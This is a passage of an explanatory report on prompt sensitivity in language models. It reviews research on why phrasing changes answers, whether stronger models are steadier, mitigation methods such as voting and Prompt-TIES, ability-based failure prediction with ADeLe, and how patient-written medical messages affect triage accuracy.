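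The climate report allows a similar comparison. The best models got 88 to 96 per cent of textbook questions right, and 71 to 77 per cent of questions about whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. That gap is less than 20 points, while challenging correct answers lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 points. Average accuracy was about 10 points lower in Swahili than in English. The task could matter more than any of these differences, however. When asked whether the combined effect of two climate policies is larger than, smaller than or equal to the sum of their individual effects, the models averaged 33.8 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

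These effects are easier to map than those of rewording, which may help on one question and hurt on the next, and users can't tell which. Splitting up an instruction lowered the score almost every time, and the studies of length and of challenges to correct answers also found losses. A map could therefore give two figures for a task such as writing database queries, one for a complete request in a new conversation and one for a request the user builds up over several turns. The second figure would have to come from testing each assistant on each task, because the loss varies so much between them.

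## Why does phrasing matter to a model, and does the effect shrink as models improve?

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why two phrasings of one question can get different answers from a model. One phrasing may make the intended task clearer, or it may be more common in the text the model learned from. Small differences between prompts may also persist or grow as the model processes them. All three explanations could be true, but researchers can't yet use any of them to predict which wording will work best for a given question.

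### Working out which task is meant

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked inside models for signs of the intended task. They phrased a request for the opposites of the same words in several ways and gave each version to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four depending on the prompt.

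Language models contain many small components called attention heads, which carry information from one part of the prompt to another. Researchers converted the output of each head into the words it most favoured. For "The capital city of Japan is", some heads produced words that describe the task, such as "cities", while others produced the answer, "Tokyo". When the task was to find opposites, the first kind produced "opposite" and "reverse". On average, 73 per cent of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few solved examples.

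Prompts that led to right answers activated more of these task heads, and more strongly. To test whether this was a cause of success, the researchers took prompts that had failed and replaced the task heads' output with an amplified average from successful prompts, which corrected some of the failures. In a programming test, amplifying the "Python" heads made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90 per cent of the time, although too much amplification made it write "Python" over and over.

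A prompt can also activate the wrong task. One of the test prompts was "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The researchers wanted the maker of each product, so the right answer was Dodge, but the model answered "America". North Korea is both the maker and the country of origin of the Hwasong-6 missile, so a person could easily have made the same mistake. Because the prompt is underspecified, it is weak evidence about the effect of wording changes that preserve meaning.

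The task heads accounted for 10 to 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task. Most of the tasks were simple lookups that a single word can describe. It is unclear whether the same mechanism matters much when someone asks a model to review a contract.

### Familiar wording

*Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) proposed that models do better with prompts that resemble their training text. This is hard to check directly, because training sets are enormous and often secret. Exact matches are also rare: only 9 of 108 prompts for a news-sorting task appeared in the training data of OPT, an open model. The paper therefore used *perplexity*, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model:

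perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)))

Here n is the number of tokens in the prompt and x_t is the token at position t. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. The hypothesis is that prompts with lower perplexity work better on average.

*Adam's Law* (2026) reports that more common paraphrases led to better results in mathematical reasoning and translation. Its mathematical proofs cover only how well the model predicts the prompt itself. The paper acknowledges that the link between a familiar question and a right answer is plausible but unproved.

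Other results cast doubt on this explanation. *The language of prompting* (2023) found no consistent link between perplexity and accuracy, and LLaMA-30B often did better with prompts that were less predictable to it. On two question sets, word frequency had almost no relation to accuracy. These models are old, but if familiarity were the main cause, models trained on similar web text should do best with similar phrasings. Cao and colleagues instead found only weak agreement between models on which phrasings worked best. Familiarity may explain why very odd layouts fail, but it probably does not explain most differences between ordinary paraphrases.

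### Differences that persist inside the network

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) offers a more mathematical explanation. A model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, h, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Two phrasings of a question give two points, h₀ and h₁. If the layers gradually brought these points together, the model would give both phrasings the same answer.

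Let f(h) be the log probability of the right answer when the model's internal state is h. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates how much this changes between the two phrasings:

f(h₁) − f(h₀) ≈ ∇f(h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

This is like estimating a walker's change in altitude from the slope of a hill and the step the walker takes. The gradient ∇f(h₀) gives the slope at the first point, and h₁ − h₀ is the step. The walker gains most by going straight uphill and nothing by going sideways along the slope. The change is therefore limited, approximately, to the steepness times the distance, a rule known as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

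|f(h₁) − f(h₀)| ≤ ‖∇f(h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If this limit were close to zero, a model would have to be insensitive to phrasing. Liu and Chu measured both parts of the limit, the distance between phrasings and the slope, in 11 models using 12 prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The slope became gentler, but the limit still rose. ResNet-101, an image classifier, instead moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread apart prompts with the same meaning instead of grouping them.

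As a test, the researchers copied the internal state from one phrasing into the model while it was processing another. Without copying, the log probability of the right answer in Qwen1.5-4B differed between phrasings by 2.49 on average, so one probability was typically about 12 times the other. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, and copying it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, or a factor of about two.

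The evidence for dispersal is weaker than it looks, because the distances being compared with ResNet's were measured on a different scale. Liu and Chu scaled the image network's points to a length of 1 before measuring, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The distance of 70 must have been measured without that scaling. The tips of two arrows move apart as the arrows get longer, even if the angle between them stays the same, so the growth to 70 may just mean that the points moved farther from the origin.

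A high limit also does not show that the answers will differ. The copying test has a similar weakness, because replacing part of one calculation with part of another should bring the results closer together whatever made them differ.

A change in log probability doesn't necessarily change the answer either. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", which probably makes every option letter more likely to come next without changing which letter is most likely. This could also explain why the template affected raw scores more than the question did in 9 of the 11 models.

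Perhaps the most useful finding is that typos usually moved the model's internal state more than stray spaces or punctuation did, and paraphrases moved it least. This may be because a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. The finding fits the large losses from damaged words that Romanou and colleagues measured, but the largest model in the internal-state work had only 4 billion parameters.

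### Are better models steadier?

*When Punctuation Matters* (2025) gives the clearest comparison. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues changed the layout of prompts on ten classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the gap between the best and worst layout for each.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average gap between layouts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 19.0 |
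| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 4.5 |

The two large models were much steadier than the two small ones, although the gap still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. DeepSeek V3 was the most accurate of the four but not the steadiest.

Part of the advantage may come from giving answers in the expected form. In a separate test of smaller models, the researchers let Gemma 2 9B write its answer and accepted only an exact match. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16 points across layouts. When they compared the probabilities of the allowed answers instead, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points.

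Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, report a "scaling law" in which higher average performance goes with lower variance. They took 12,000 instructions, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, and gave all 132,000 prompts to Qwen-plus. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 100. The relation between an instruction's mean score and its standard deviation across variants was

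mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

An instruction with a standard deviation of 5 would have a mean of about 88, and one with a standard deviation of 20 would have a mean of about 72. The standard deviation explained 70 per cent of the differences in the mean.

Only one model answered the prompts, so the result shows that its answers varied less on instructions it handled well, not that better models are steadier. Part of the relation is also arithmetic, because a single failure lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. Eleven answers that all score 90 have a standard deviation of zero. If one of them drops to 20, the mean falls to 84 and the standard deviation rises to 20. Some variants also made the instructions vaguer or buried them in irrelevant text, so not all of the variance comes from harmless rewording.

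Evidence is mixed on whether sensitivity to phrasing shrinks as models improve. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models were generally steadier, whereas Romanou and colleagues found commercial models similarly susceptible to altered prompts despite their higher average scores. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, sensitivity to paraphrased robot instructions tended to rise with size within the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.1 steadier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less steady.

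Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software. Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Their overall score combines several kinds of reliability. The part that concerns phrasing is

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on originals, 1)

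This ratio can miss a good deal of sensitivity, because the answers that paraphrasing fixes cancel out those it breaks.

A five-day project in mid-2026 looked across 14 models for a link between capability and stability in alignment tests, which check for problems such as dishonesty and sycophancy. It found no clear trend, but its data are too weak to provide much evidence for or against one. The team used only seven base prompts and ran each variation four times, and many models already scored close to the minimum or maximum on the original prompts. With four runs of a yes-or-no outcome, the standard error can be as high as 25 percentage points.

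The strongest models' average accuracy seems to vary less than that of weaker models when only the prompt's layout changes. But larger models are not always steadier than smaller ones, and there is less evidence about whether phrasing still matters on questions that are hard for a strong model.

### Less room to vary

A model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary, however sensitive it is on the few questions it finds hard. This is a *ceiling effect*. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions:

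| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right in every phrasing | 700 | 960 |
| Questions right in half of the phrasings | 300 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 98% |
| Questions on which two random phrasings disagree | 15% | 2% |

The newer model looks more than seven times as stable. This helps someone with ordinary questions, because far fewer of the answers depend on the wording. But on the 40 questions the model has not mastered, phrasing matters as much as before. A specialist who mostly asks such questions would see no gain in stability.

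The ceiling effect does not explain the difference between models in the table of layouts above. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 7B were both about 60 per cent accurate, so they had almost the same room to vary, yet the gap between layouts was six times as large for Qwen. This comparison is therefore stronger evidence than one between a model at 60 per cent and another at 98.

Low variance can also mislead at the bottom of the scale, because a model that fails a question in every phrasing has zero variance and looks perfectly stable. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, therefore measures variance only on questions that the model gets right in at least one phrasing. This removes the questions it always fails but keeps those it always gets right, so the ceiling effect remains.

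A better model can look less stable because its scores are further from the floor. Sadrieh cites a result from Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across phrasings rose from 13.3 points for the smallest Llama-2 chat model to 15.6 for the largest, although the largest performed better. The largest model's average win rate was only about 29 per cent, and below 50 per cent a higher average leaves more room for variation. The result is therefore weak evidence that larger models are more sensitive.

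A fairer test would give stronger models harder questions, so that every model started from about the same accuracy. It would also run each phrasing several times to separate the effect of phrasing from random variation.

### Voting over several phrasings

A system can reduce the effect of phrasing by asking a model the same question in several templates and returning the most common answer. When Seleznyov and colleagues did this, the average gap between layouts fell from 3.2 points to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. The gap shrank in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. Average accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for each model.

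Taking a majority vote across phrasings can make a model's answers more stable without making them much more accurate, because it favours whichever answer the model usually gives, even a wrong one. Suppose a model is asked a yes-or-no question in five phrasings, and the results are independent. If it has an 80 per cent chance of being right each time, the majority will be right 94 per cent of the time. If its chance is only 40 per cent, the majority will be right 32 per cent of the time.

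Counting votes across five templates requires five runs, one for each. Averaging the probabilities instead takes just as many runs and worked less well on eight smaller models. It reduced the gap significantly on only four of them and lowered accuracy, because one very poor layout could drag down the average.

*Batch calibration* takes much less computation, adding almost none. Lu and colleagues found that a badly ordered prompt could make a model label far too many reviews positive. Calibration corrects this kind of bias by subtracting each label's average log probability over a batch of cases from its log probability in each case. It reduced the gap significantly on six of the eight models and raised accuracy on all of them. But it assumes that the labels are about equally common, and its performance fell more than that of the other methods when 90 per cent of the cases had the same label.

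Calibration doesn't help in an ordinary conversation, because a chat user has no batch of cases and usually cannot see the probabilities. Voting could help with questions that have short answers, such as whether a lease allows pets, and the assistant could do it without the user noticing. Voting is harder to apply to an essay or a holiday plan, because no two answers will be the same.

### Rewriting the prompt automatically

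Xie and colleagues built a system that rewrites a prompt before the model answers, adding technical terms and explicit instructions. The judge's scores varied less on all six kinds of task they tested. On programming, the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the average score rose from 77 to 83. But the average fell from 79 to 73 on creative writing and from 83.5 to 81.5 on health questions.

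Rewriting a prompt can change the request. In one example, the user asks for a Python function to sort a list, and the new prompt specifies QuickSort, one particular sorting method. Naming a method makes the answers more alike. A programmer might not mind, but the same narrowing could give someone who wanted an unusual short story a duller one.

### Training a model to ignore phrasing

Developers can also train a model on several phrasings of each example, which requires no extra computation when people later use the model. Sadrieh trained four models this way on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. Simply mixing the phrasings gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but it did not reliably reduce the variance between phrasings.

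Phrasing may matter partly because different phrasings change a model's parameters in different directions during training. Each training example produces a proposed change to every parameter. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two phrasings of the same examples produced opposite changes for 57 per cent of the parameters. Averaging the proposed changes reduced their size by about a fifth.

Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest proposed changes. For each parameter, it then compares the total of the positive changes with the total of the negative ones and averages only the changes on the larger side. If four phrasings produce changes of +3, +2, +1 and −2, and none has been discarded, the ordinary average is +1. Prompt-TIES leaves out the −2 and makes a change of +2.

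This method and a close variant roughly halved the variance between phrasings on the two small models, which have about a billion parameters or fewer. Llama-3.2-1B lost some accuracy, while Qwen3-0.6B was both more accurate and steadier than with any other method. The advantage disappeared on two models with 8 billion parameters, which Sadrieh had trained with LoRA, a technique that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA's changes cannot be merged in the same simple way. When Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA to train eight models on varied layouts, only one became significantly steadier.

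The main drawback is extra training, because a model has to process each example in every phrasing. Prompt-TIES also needs memory for a separate set of suggested changes for each phrasing. A single run took six to ten hours, on one high-end graphics processor for the small models and four for the larger ones. Training a leading chat assistant this way would take far more computation, and success on models with a billion parameters is weak evidence that the method would work on a model that large.

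If it did work, users would benefit without having to do anything, but steadier answers would not always be more accurate. Sadrieh examined six questions on which ordinary training had produced especially unstable answers. After Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way in every phrasing, but one of those four answers was wrong. Someone who reworded that question to check the answer would get the same mistake again.

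## Can failures be described by task, difficulty or required abilities?

A model that answered every phrasing of a question the same way would still make mistakes, and users would still want to know where. A map of those mistakes could sort questions by task, by difficulty, by the abilities they require, or by narrower groups of cases that have caused problems before.

Any such unit has to pass two tests. A unit passes the *prediction test* if it helps predict whether the model will get a new item right. Grouping questions by the day they were typed fails this test, although users could easily do it. A unit passes the *recognition test* if a user can tell which unit an item belongs to before asking the model. The category "questions this model gets wrong" would predict failure perfectly, but it fails the recognition test because nobody could identify those questions in advance.

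Researchers often measure prediction by pairing an item the model got right with one it got wrong, and checking whether the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success. The share of pairs in the correct order, with ties counting as half, is called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. In the worked example of the two tasks with accuracies of 62.5 and 87.5 per cent, the task label alone scores 0.67. Within a single task, the label always scores 0.5, because it gives every item the same chance of success.

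### Difficulty

People tend to expect a machine to fail on hard questions before it fails on easy ones. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested that expectation on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The results are now history, since all of those models date from 2023 or earlier, but the experiment varied difficulty and phrasing together. It used five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Example | What made an item harder |
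|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | More carrying |
| Anagrams | Rearrange "ngiotuq" to make a word | More letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within 98 km of Altea | A less well-known city |
| Science | Answer a multiple-choice question, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings of difficulty |
| Transformations | List a patient's drugs in alphabetical order | Longer texts and more changes |

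In the first of two human studies, people estimated how hard the test items were. The researchers used these estimates to put all five benchmarks on one scale, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and a 16-letter anagram scored 97. Each model then answered every item in 15 natural phrasings taken from sources such as textbooks, exams and the internet. In total, the models gave about 4.2 million answers.

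Difficulty partly predicted failures. Accuracy fell as items got harder, and the correlation was high everywhere except for the BLOOM models on addition. But the models made errors at almost every difficulty level. No LLaMA model reached 60 per cent accuracy even on the easiest items of any benchmark. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, and did not clearly improve on the easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. With a map based on these results, users could have anticipated errors on hard questions but could not have assumed that answers to easy ones were correct.

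Difficulty also does fairly well on the recognition test, because people's expectations tracked the models' errors. But people had trouble using that knowledge. When participants in the second human study judged whether models' answers were right, they often accepted wrong ones, and they did not reject more answers as the questions got harder. The exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where they seldom accepted a wrong answer, probably because anyone can check those.

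Difficulty does little to predict where phrasing matters. Models tuned to follow instructions varied less across the 15 phrasings than untuned ones, but pockets of variability remained at both easy and hard levels. Some phrasings reduced errors on hard items but increased them on easy ones, so a user who chose a phrasing because it worked on a hard problem could have done worse on easy ones.

A single difficulty score also mixes different reasons for failure. A sum of two 100-digit numbers is hard because it takes many steps, while a question about an obscure town is hard because few people know the answer. A model could be good at one and bad at the other.

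### Required abilities

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of the same researchers, tried to separate these reasons in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), describes each item by what it demands of whoever answers it.

It starts with 18 rubrics that each rate an item from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and picking out relevant information. Five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how long it takes to complete. For example, a puzzle might describe how five groups overlap, and the solver has to work out how the first relates to the last. It could rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds. A level should mean the same thing on every rubric. As a rule of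 thumb, about one person in ten can meet a demand at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4.

GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the items, and their agreed ratings matched GPT-4o's well, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. However, all five were among the paper's authors, according to the 2025 version by Zhou and colleagues, so ordinary users might apply the rubrics differently.

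Next, 15 models answered all the items. For each scale, the researchers kept only the items on which no other demand was higher than the one being measured, and fitted a falling S-shaped curve to each model's success rate at each level. A model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. Its success rate was higher below that level, though not necessarily perfect. The level is more useful on some scales than others, because success fell steeply with the demand for attention but only gradually with the demand for knowledge of the social sciences.

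A profile of all 18 abilities can show why a task name is a poor guide to where a model will fail. One DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored 90.5 per cent on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, 61.8 per cent on the easier ones in OlymMATH, and 13.3 per cent on the harder ones. Its quantitative reasoning ability was 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem requires about 2, while the hard OlymMATH problems require around 4 and sometimes 5. A single entry for "mathematics" would hide this difference, but separate entries for school problems and Olympiad problems would show most of it. The example therefore supports narrower task names as much as ability scales.

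Labelling a map of failures with benchmark names can also mislead, because a benchmark may not mainly test what its name suggests. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but success on it depends largely on finding the right details in the information supplied. By the researchers' criteria, none of the 20 benchmarks tested its intended ability over a wide range of difficulty without also placing substantial demands on other abilities.

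### How well required abilities predict success

Comparing abilities with demands gives a rough prediction without any further training. For an ability a and a demand d on the same scale, Zhou and colleagues use this formula in the paper's supplement:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(d − a))

An ability of 4.5 gives a 92 per cent chance of success at a demand of 2 and a 38 per cent chance at a demand of 5. Combining the results for all the scales, with extra weight on the low ones, produced an AUROC of 0.76.

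The main predictor, a random forest, does better. It combines the outputs of many decision trees to estimate the probability that a model will succeed on an item, using the item's 18 demand levels and the chance that a guess would fail. The researchers trained one random forest for each model and compared it with a version of Llama they trained to predict success from the text of the question.

| Items to predict | AUROC, demand levels | Calibration error, demand levels | AUROC, Llama reading the question |
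|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. To get the calibration error, the researchers sorted the predictions into bands and compared the predicted with the actual success rate in each:

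calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |predicted_b − actual_b|

n_b is the number of items in band b and N is the total. An error of 0.04 means the predicted chances were about four percentage points off on average, even on unfamiliar benchmarks. That is accurate enough for a company to estimate how many errors to expect. The AUROC of 0.75 is less impressive, because it means the predictions put one pair in four in the wrong order.

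Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, reports accuracy of about 88 per cent on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This appears to be the predictor's AUROC for those two models on tasks it had already seen, which was 0.88 and 0.87. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.85 and 0.84. AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions.

Newer kinds of model may be harder to predict. On benchmarks left out of training, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for o1, which reasons at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the collection had too few very hard items to show where the strongest models fail. Today's assistants are much stronger than o1, so the same items would probably show even less about where they fail.

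Required abilities also predicted success better than sorting items into six types of work, such as summarising, technical help and reviewing. This is evidence against a very coarse task map, but weaker evidence against a map with 50 narrow entries, which might predict success considerably better.

Some of ADeLe's predictive power has little to do with ability. A predictor given only how unusual an item was, how long it took and how easy it was to guess scored 0.74 on familiar tasks, but only 0.64 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A predictor given six of the 19 numbers scored 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on unfamiliar benchmarks, close to the results for the full set.

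Even six scales are too many for the recognition test, because people won't rate a question for abstraction and logical reasoning before typing it. Software could do the rating instead, and the assistant could then show a warning or pass the question to a stronger model. Having a language model apply 18 rubrics to every question before answering it would take considerable computation, although a smaller set of scales would reduce this. ADeLe therefore seems better suited to warnings that appear beside an answer than to a map that people read in advance.

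### What good prediction says about phrasing

ADeLe's results do not measure prompt sensitivity. The calibration results for GPT-4o cover 16,108 answers, one for each item, so there are no alternative phrasings to compare. Zhou and colleagues accept that their predictor misses phrasing, among other things. Two very similar phrasings would typically get the same demand levels, and therefore the same predicted chance of success, even if the model got one right and the other wrong.

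Good prediction limits how much phrasing can matter. In the worked example with eight items, phrasing accounted for 33 per cent of the variance in the first version and 79 per cent in the second. A predictor given the model's exact success rate on each item, but not the phrasing, would have an AUROC of 0.96 in the first version and 0.77 in the second. It could therefore reach 0.84, ADeLe's score on familiar tasks, only in the first version. This suggests that phrasing did not dominate the results for ADeLe's models, though it could still have had a substantial effect.

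Lucky guesses, memorised answers, random variation between runs, and mistakes in rating and marking all make success harder to predict, so the gap between 0.84 and a perfect score does not measure the effect of phrasing either.

Good calibration is even weaker evidence. Suppose a model answers each item correctly in eight of ten phrasings, and the two phrasings that fail differ from item to item. A predictor that always gave an 80 per cent chance of success would be perfectly calibrated, even though the phrasing would determine whether each answer was correct.

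### Named groups of cases

Stringham and colleagues take the more practical approach of finding groups of items with high error rates and warning people about them by name. They applied their threshold of one wrong answer in three to MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by 49 curriculum standards, and to two parts of MMLU sorted by subject.

Subject labels were more useful for describing GPT-3.5-turbo's errors in the health part of MMLU than in the mathematics part. Two health subjects were over the threshold, and a short warning about them could have covered 36.7 per cent of the health errors. In mathematics, every subject was over the threshold, so the subject names could not separate safe questions from risky ones, and the only possible advice was to avoid the model for all the mathematics subjects.

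At the threshold, the model still gets two thirds of the items right. A user who would get only half of them right alone would do worse by following the warning to avoid the model.

This may help explain why, in a 2023 study by Mozannar and colleagues, teaching people descriptions of where GPT-3.5-turbo was strong and weak did not improve their accuracy on MMLU questions they answered with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person can correctly decide not to trust the model and still not know the answer. They reused the questions and descriptions from that study, added some questions that fitted none of the descriptions, and asked 20 participants only whether they would use the AI.

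Teaching helped on this measure, with an average improvement of 0.88 standard deviations, which is usually considered large. Some of the gain could have come from seeing the questions twice, because participants saw the same 20 questions before and after the lesson and the study had no untaught comparison group. The study also did not measure whether participants would have answered more questions correctly.

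The results by subject are informative about the recognition test. The table shows how often participants correctly anticipated whether the model would fail.

| Subject | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |

The descriptions had mentioned all but one of the subjects that improved. They had not mentioned statistics or machine learning. Participants had learned that the model tends to fail on mathematical questions with quantitative calculations, and they seem to have matched the statistics and machine learning questions to that description. They could apply a warning that named a question's subject, but they also applied broader descriptions to questions those descriptions did not cover. There were only 20 questions in all, so the figure for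 any one subject is rough.

When Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o the items that a model had got wrong and asked what those items had in common, its descriptions usually came fairly close to the known groups. Descriptions from the more elaborate method in the 2023 study never averaged more than 3.25 out of 5 for how well they matched. Poor descriptions may be another reason why the earlier lessons failed.

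### Would the groups survive rewording?

Stringham and colleagues did not reword the problems, so their results do not show whether the same groups would appear under other phrasings. Evidence on averages suggests that the worst groups would. Mild rewording usually moves average accuracy by a few points when the scoring is fair, and a change of that size would leave a group with a 60 per cent error rate far above the threshold of one in three.

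The classification of groups near the threshold is less certain. MathCAMPS has about 100 problems per standard, so an error rate near one third has a standard error of almost five percentage points from the choice of problems alone. Picking the worst of 49 groups also favours those whose error rates were high partly by chance. Some would probably drop below the threshold in a second test even if the wording stayed the same.

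The scoring needs checking too. Stringham and colleagues left one standard out of their analysis because accuracy on it was zero. A model that can do most school mathematics might fail every problem of one kind, but it would also score zero if the scoring rule rejected the way it writes correct answers to those problems.

Changes in context could move groups much further than rewording does. With GPT-4.1, for example, database queries crossed the threshold only when the request came over several turns.

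A group of failures can also persist when prompts are reworded, even if the individual failures in it change. In the worked example, task A had the same accuracy whether its failures stayed on the same items or moved to different items when the phrasing changed.

### A map with two entries for each task

One way to distinguish these cases would be to give each task two entries, its accuracy and its phrasing share. This proposal is an inference from the evidence, not an established method. Its closest precedent is in the 2024 study of difficulty, in which Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers report *prompting stability* alongside accuracy. They define it as

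s = ½ × [P(right again | right) + P(wrong again | wrong)]

where "again" means in another randomly chosen phrasing of the same item. They then rescale s, which runs from 0.5 to 1, to a score between 0 and 100.

This turns out to be the phrasing share in another form. Let p be the model's overall accuracy and V the item part of the variance, the mean of (p_i − p)². Then

P(right again | right) = p + V/p

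P(wrong again | wrong) = (1 − p) + V/(1 − p)

Adding the two gives 1 + V/(p(1 − p)). The fraction is the item share, so s = (1 + item share)/2. After rescaling, prompting stability is 100 minus the phrasing share in per cent, so a stability of 67 means a phrasing share of 33 per cent.

The two-entry map would therefore need no new statistics, only results for each task. The worked example shows what it would add:

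| Task | Accuracy | Phrasing share | Chance that another phrasing corrects a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first version | 62.5% | 27% | 17% |
| A, second version | 62.5% | 100% | 62.5% |
| B | 87.5% | 57% | 50% |

The phrasing share separates the two versions of task A, but it may still be the wrong number to show users. Task B's share is twice that of the first version of task A, even though two phrasings disagree on 12.5 per cent of items in both. The share is higher only because task B has less variation overall. The disagreement rate in the last column is easier to understand and shows directly whether rewording is worth the effort. It is one minus the second probability in the formula for s, so a developer who measured prompting stability would already have it.

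The second entry would be worth printing only if it varied between tasks, and it probably does. Romanou and colleagues found that phrasing shares differed between benchmarks. Small changes to a request also reduced GPT-5's performance far more when the whole answer had to be in capitals than when the answer needed a title.

Measuring prompt sensitivity properly would take more work than running an ordinary benchmark, because each phrasing needs at least two runs to separate its effect from luck. With 100 items, five phrasings and two runs, each task would take 1,000 answers, and a map of 50 tasks would take 50,000 for every new model. The phrasings should also be ones people use. Zhou and colleagues did not know how common their 15 phrasings were, but a company with records of its users' requests could find out.

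Rewording also helps only when the user can tell that the new answer is better. Anyone can check that "quoting" uses all the letters of "ngiotuq". But if two phrasings of a geography question produce two different cities, the user knows only that at least one is wrong and still has to find out which.

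## What goes wrong when people write their own prompts?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the prompts and tried to keep the necessary facts in every version. Ordinary users often leave out a fact because they do not know it matters. A missing fact can affect the answer far more than a synonym or a stray space, but it is a different problem from prompt sensitivity.

### Different words or different facts

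Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* (2026) describes two people who asked GPT-4o about the same imaginary patient, who had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke that causes bleeding around the brain. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room.

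*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) presents the conversations, which come from its experiment, as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages. But the messages contain different facts. A sudden headache that is the worst of someone's life is a classic sign of a brain haemorrhage, whereas a terrible headache has many possible causes. A doctor with only these messages might also have treated the first as more urgent.

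A strict test of prompt sensitivity would compare the first message with a paraphrase, such as "out of nowhere I got a headache more painful than any I've had before". If GPT-4o had recommended a dark room in reply to the paraphrase, the phrasing would have caused the error.

GPT-4o still gave the second person poor advice. A bad headache with a stiff neck can be a sign of meningitis, so it should at least have asked how the headache began. Chance may also have played a part, since each message got only one reply.

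Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, came closer to a strict test. They took 60 case descriptions from an earlier study of ChatGPT Health and had a language model rewrite them as patients' messages, without adding or removing any facts. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged how urgently each patient needed care. The table shows how often their answers were in the acceptable range.

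| Form of the answer | Original wording | Patient's wording |
|---|---|---|
| One letter | 81.8% | 84.4% |
| Free text | 80.6% | 78.7% |

Rewording raised accuracy by about 3 points in one format and lowered it by about 2 in the other. These small differences may not come entirely from the wording, because the original one-letter prompt contained extra instructions, such as a ban on clarifying questions.

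A doctor checked the 60 messages that a language model had rewritten and found that eight (13 per cent) had changed the content or the apparent urgency, so the researchers replaced them. Four of the eight had softened the signs of urgency, much as replacing "worst ever" with "terrible" would. The model had written instructions to preserve every fact, so people describing their own symptoms will probably lose facts more often.

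### An experiment with 1,298 people

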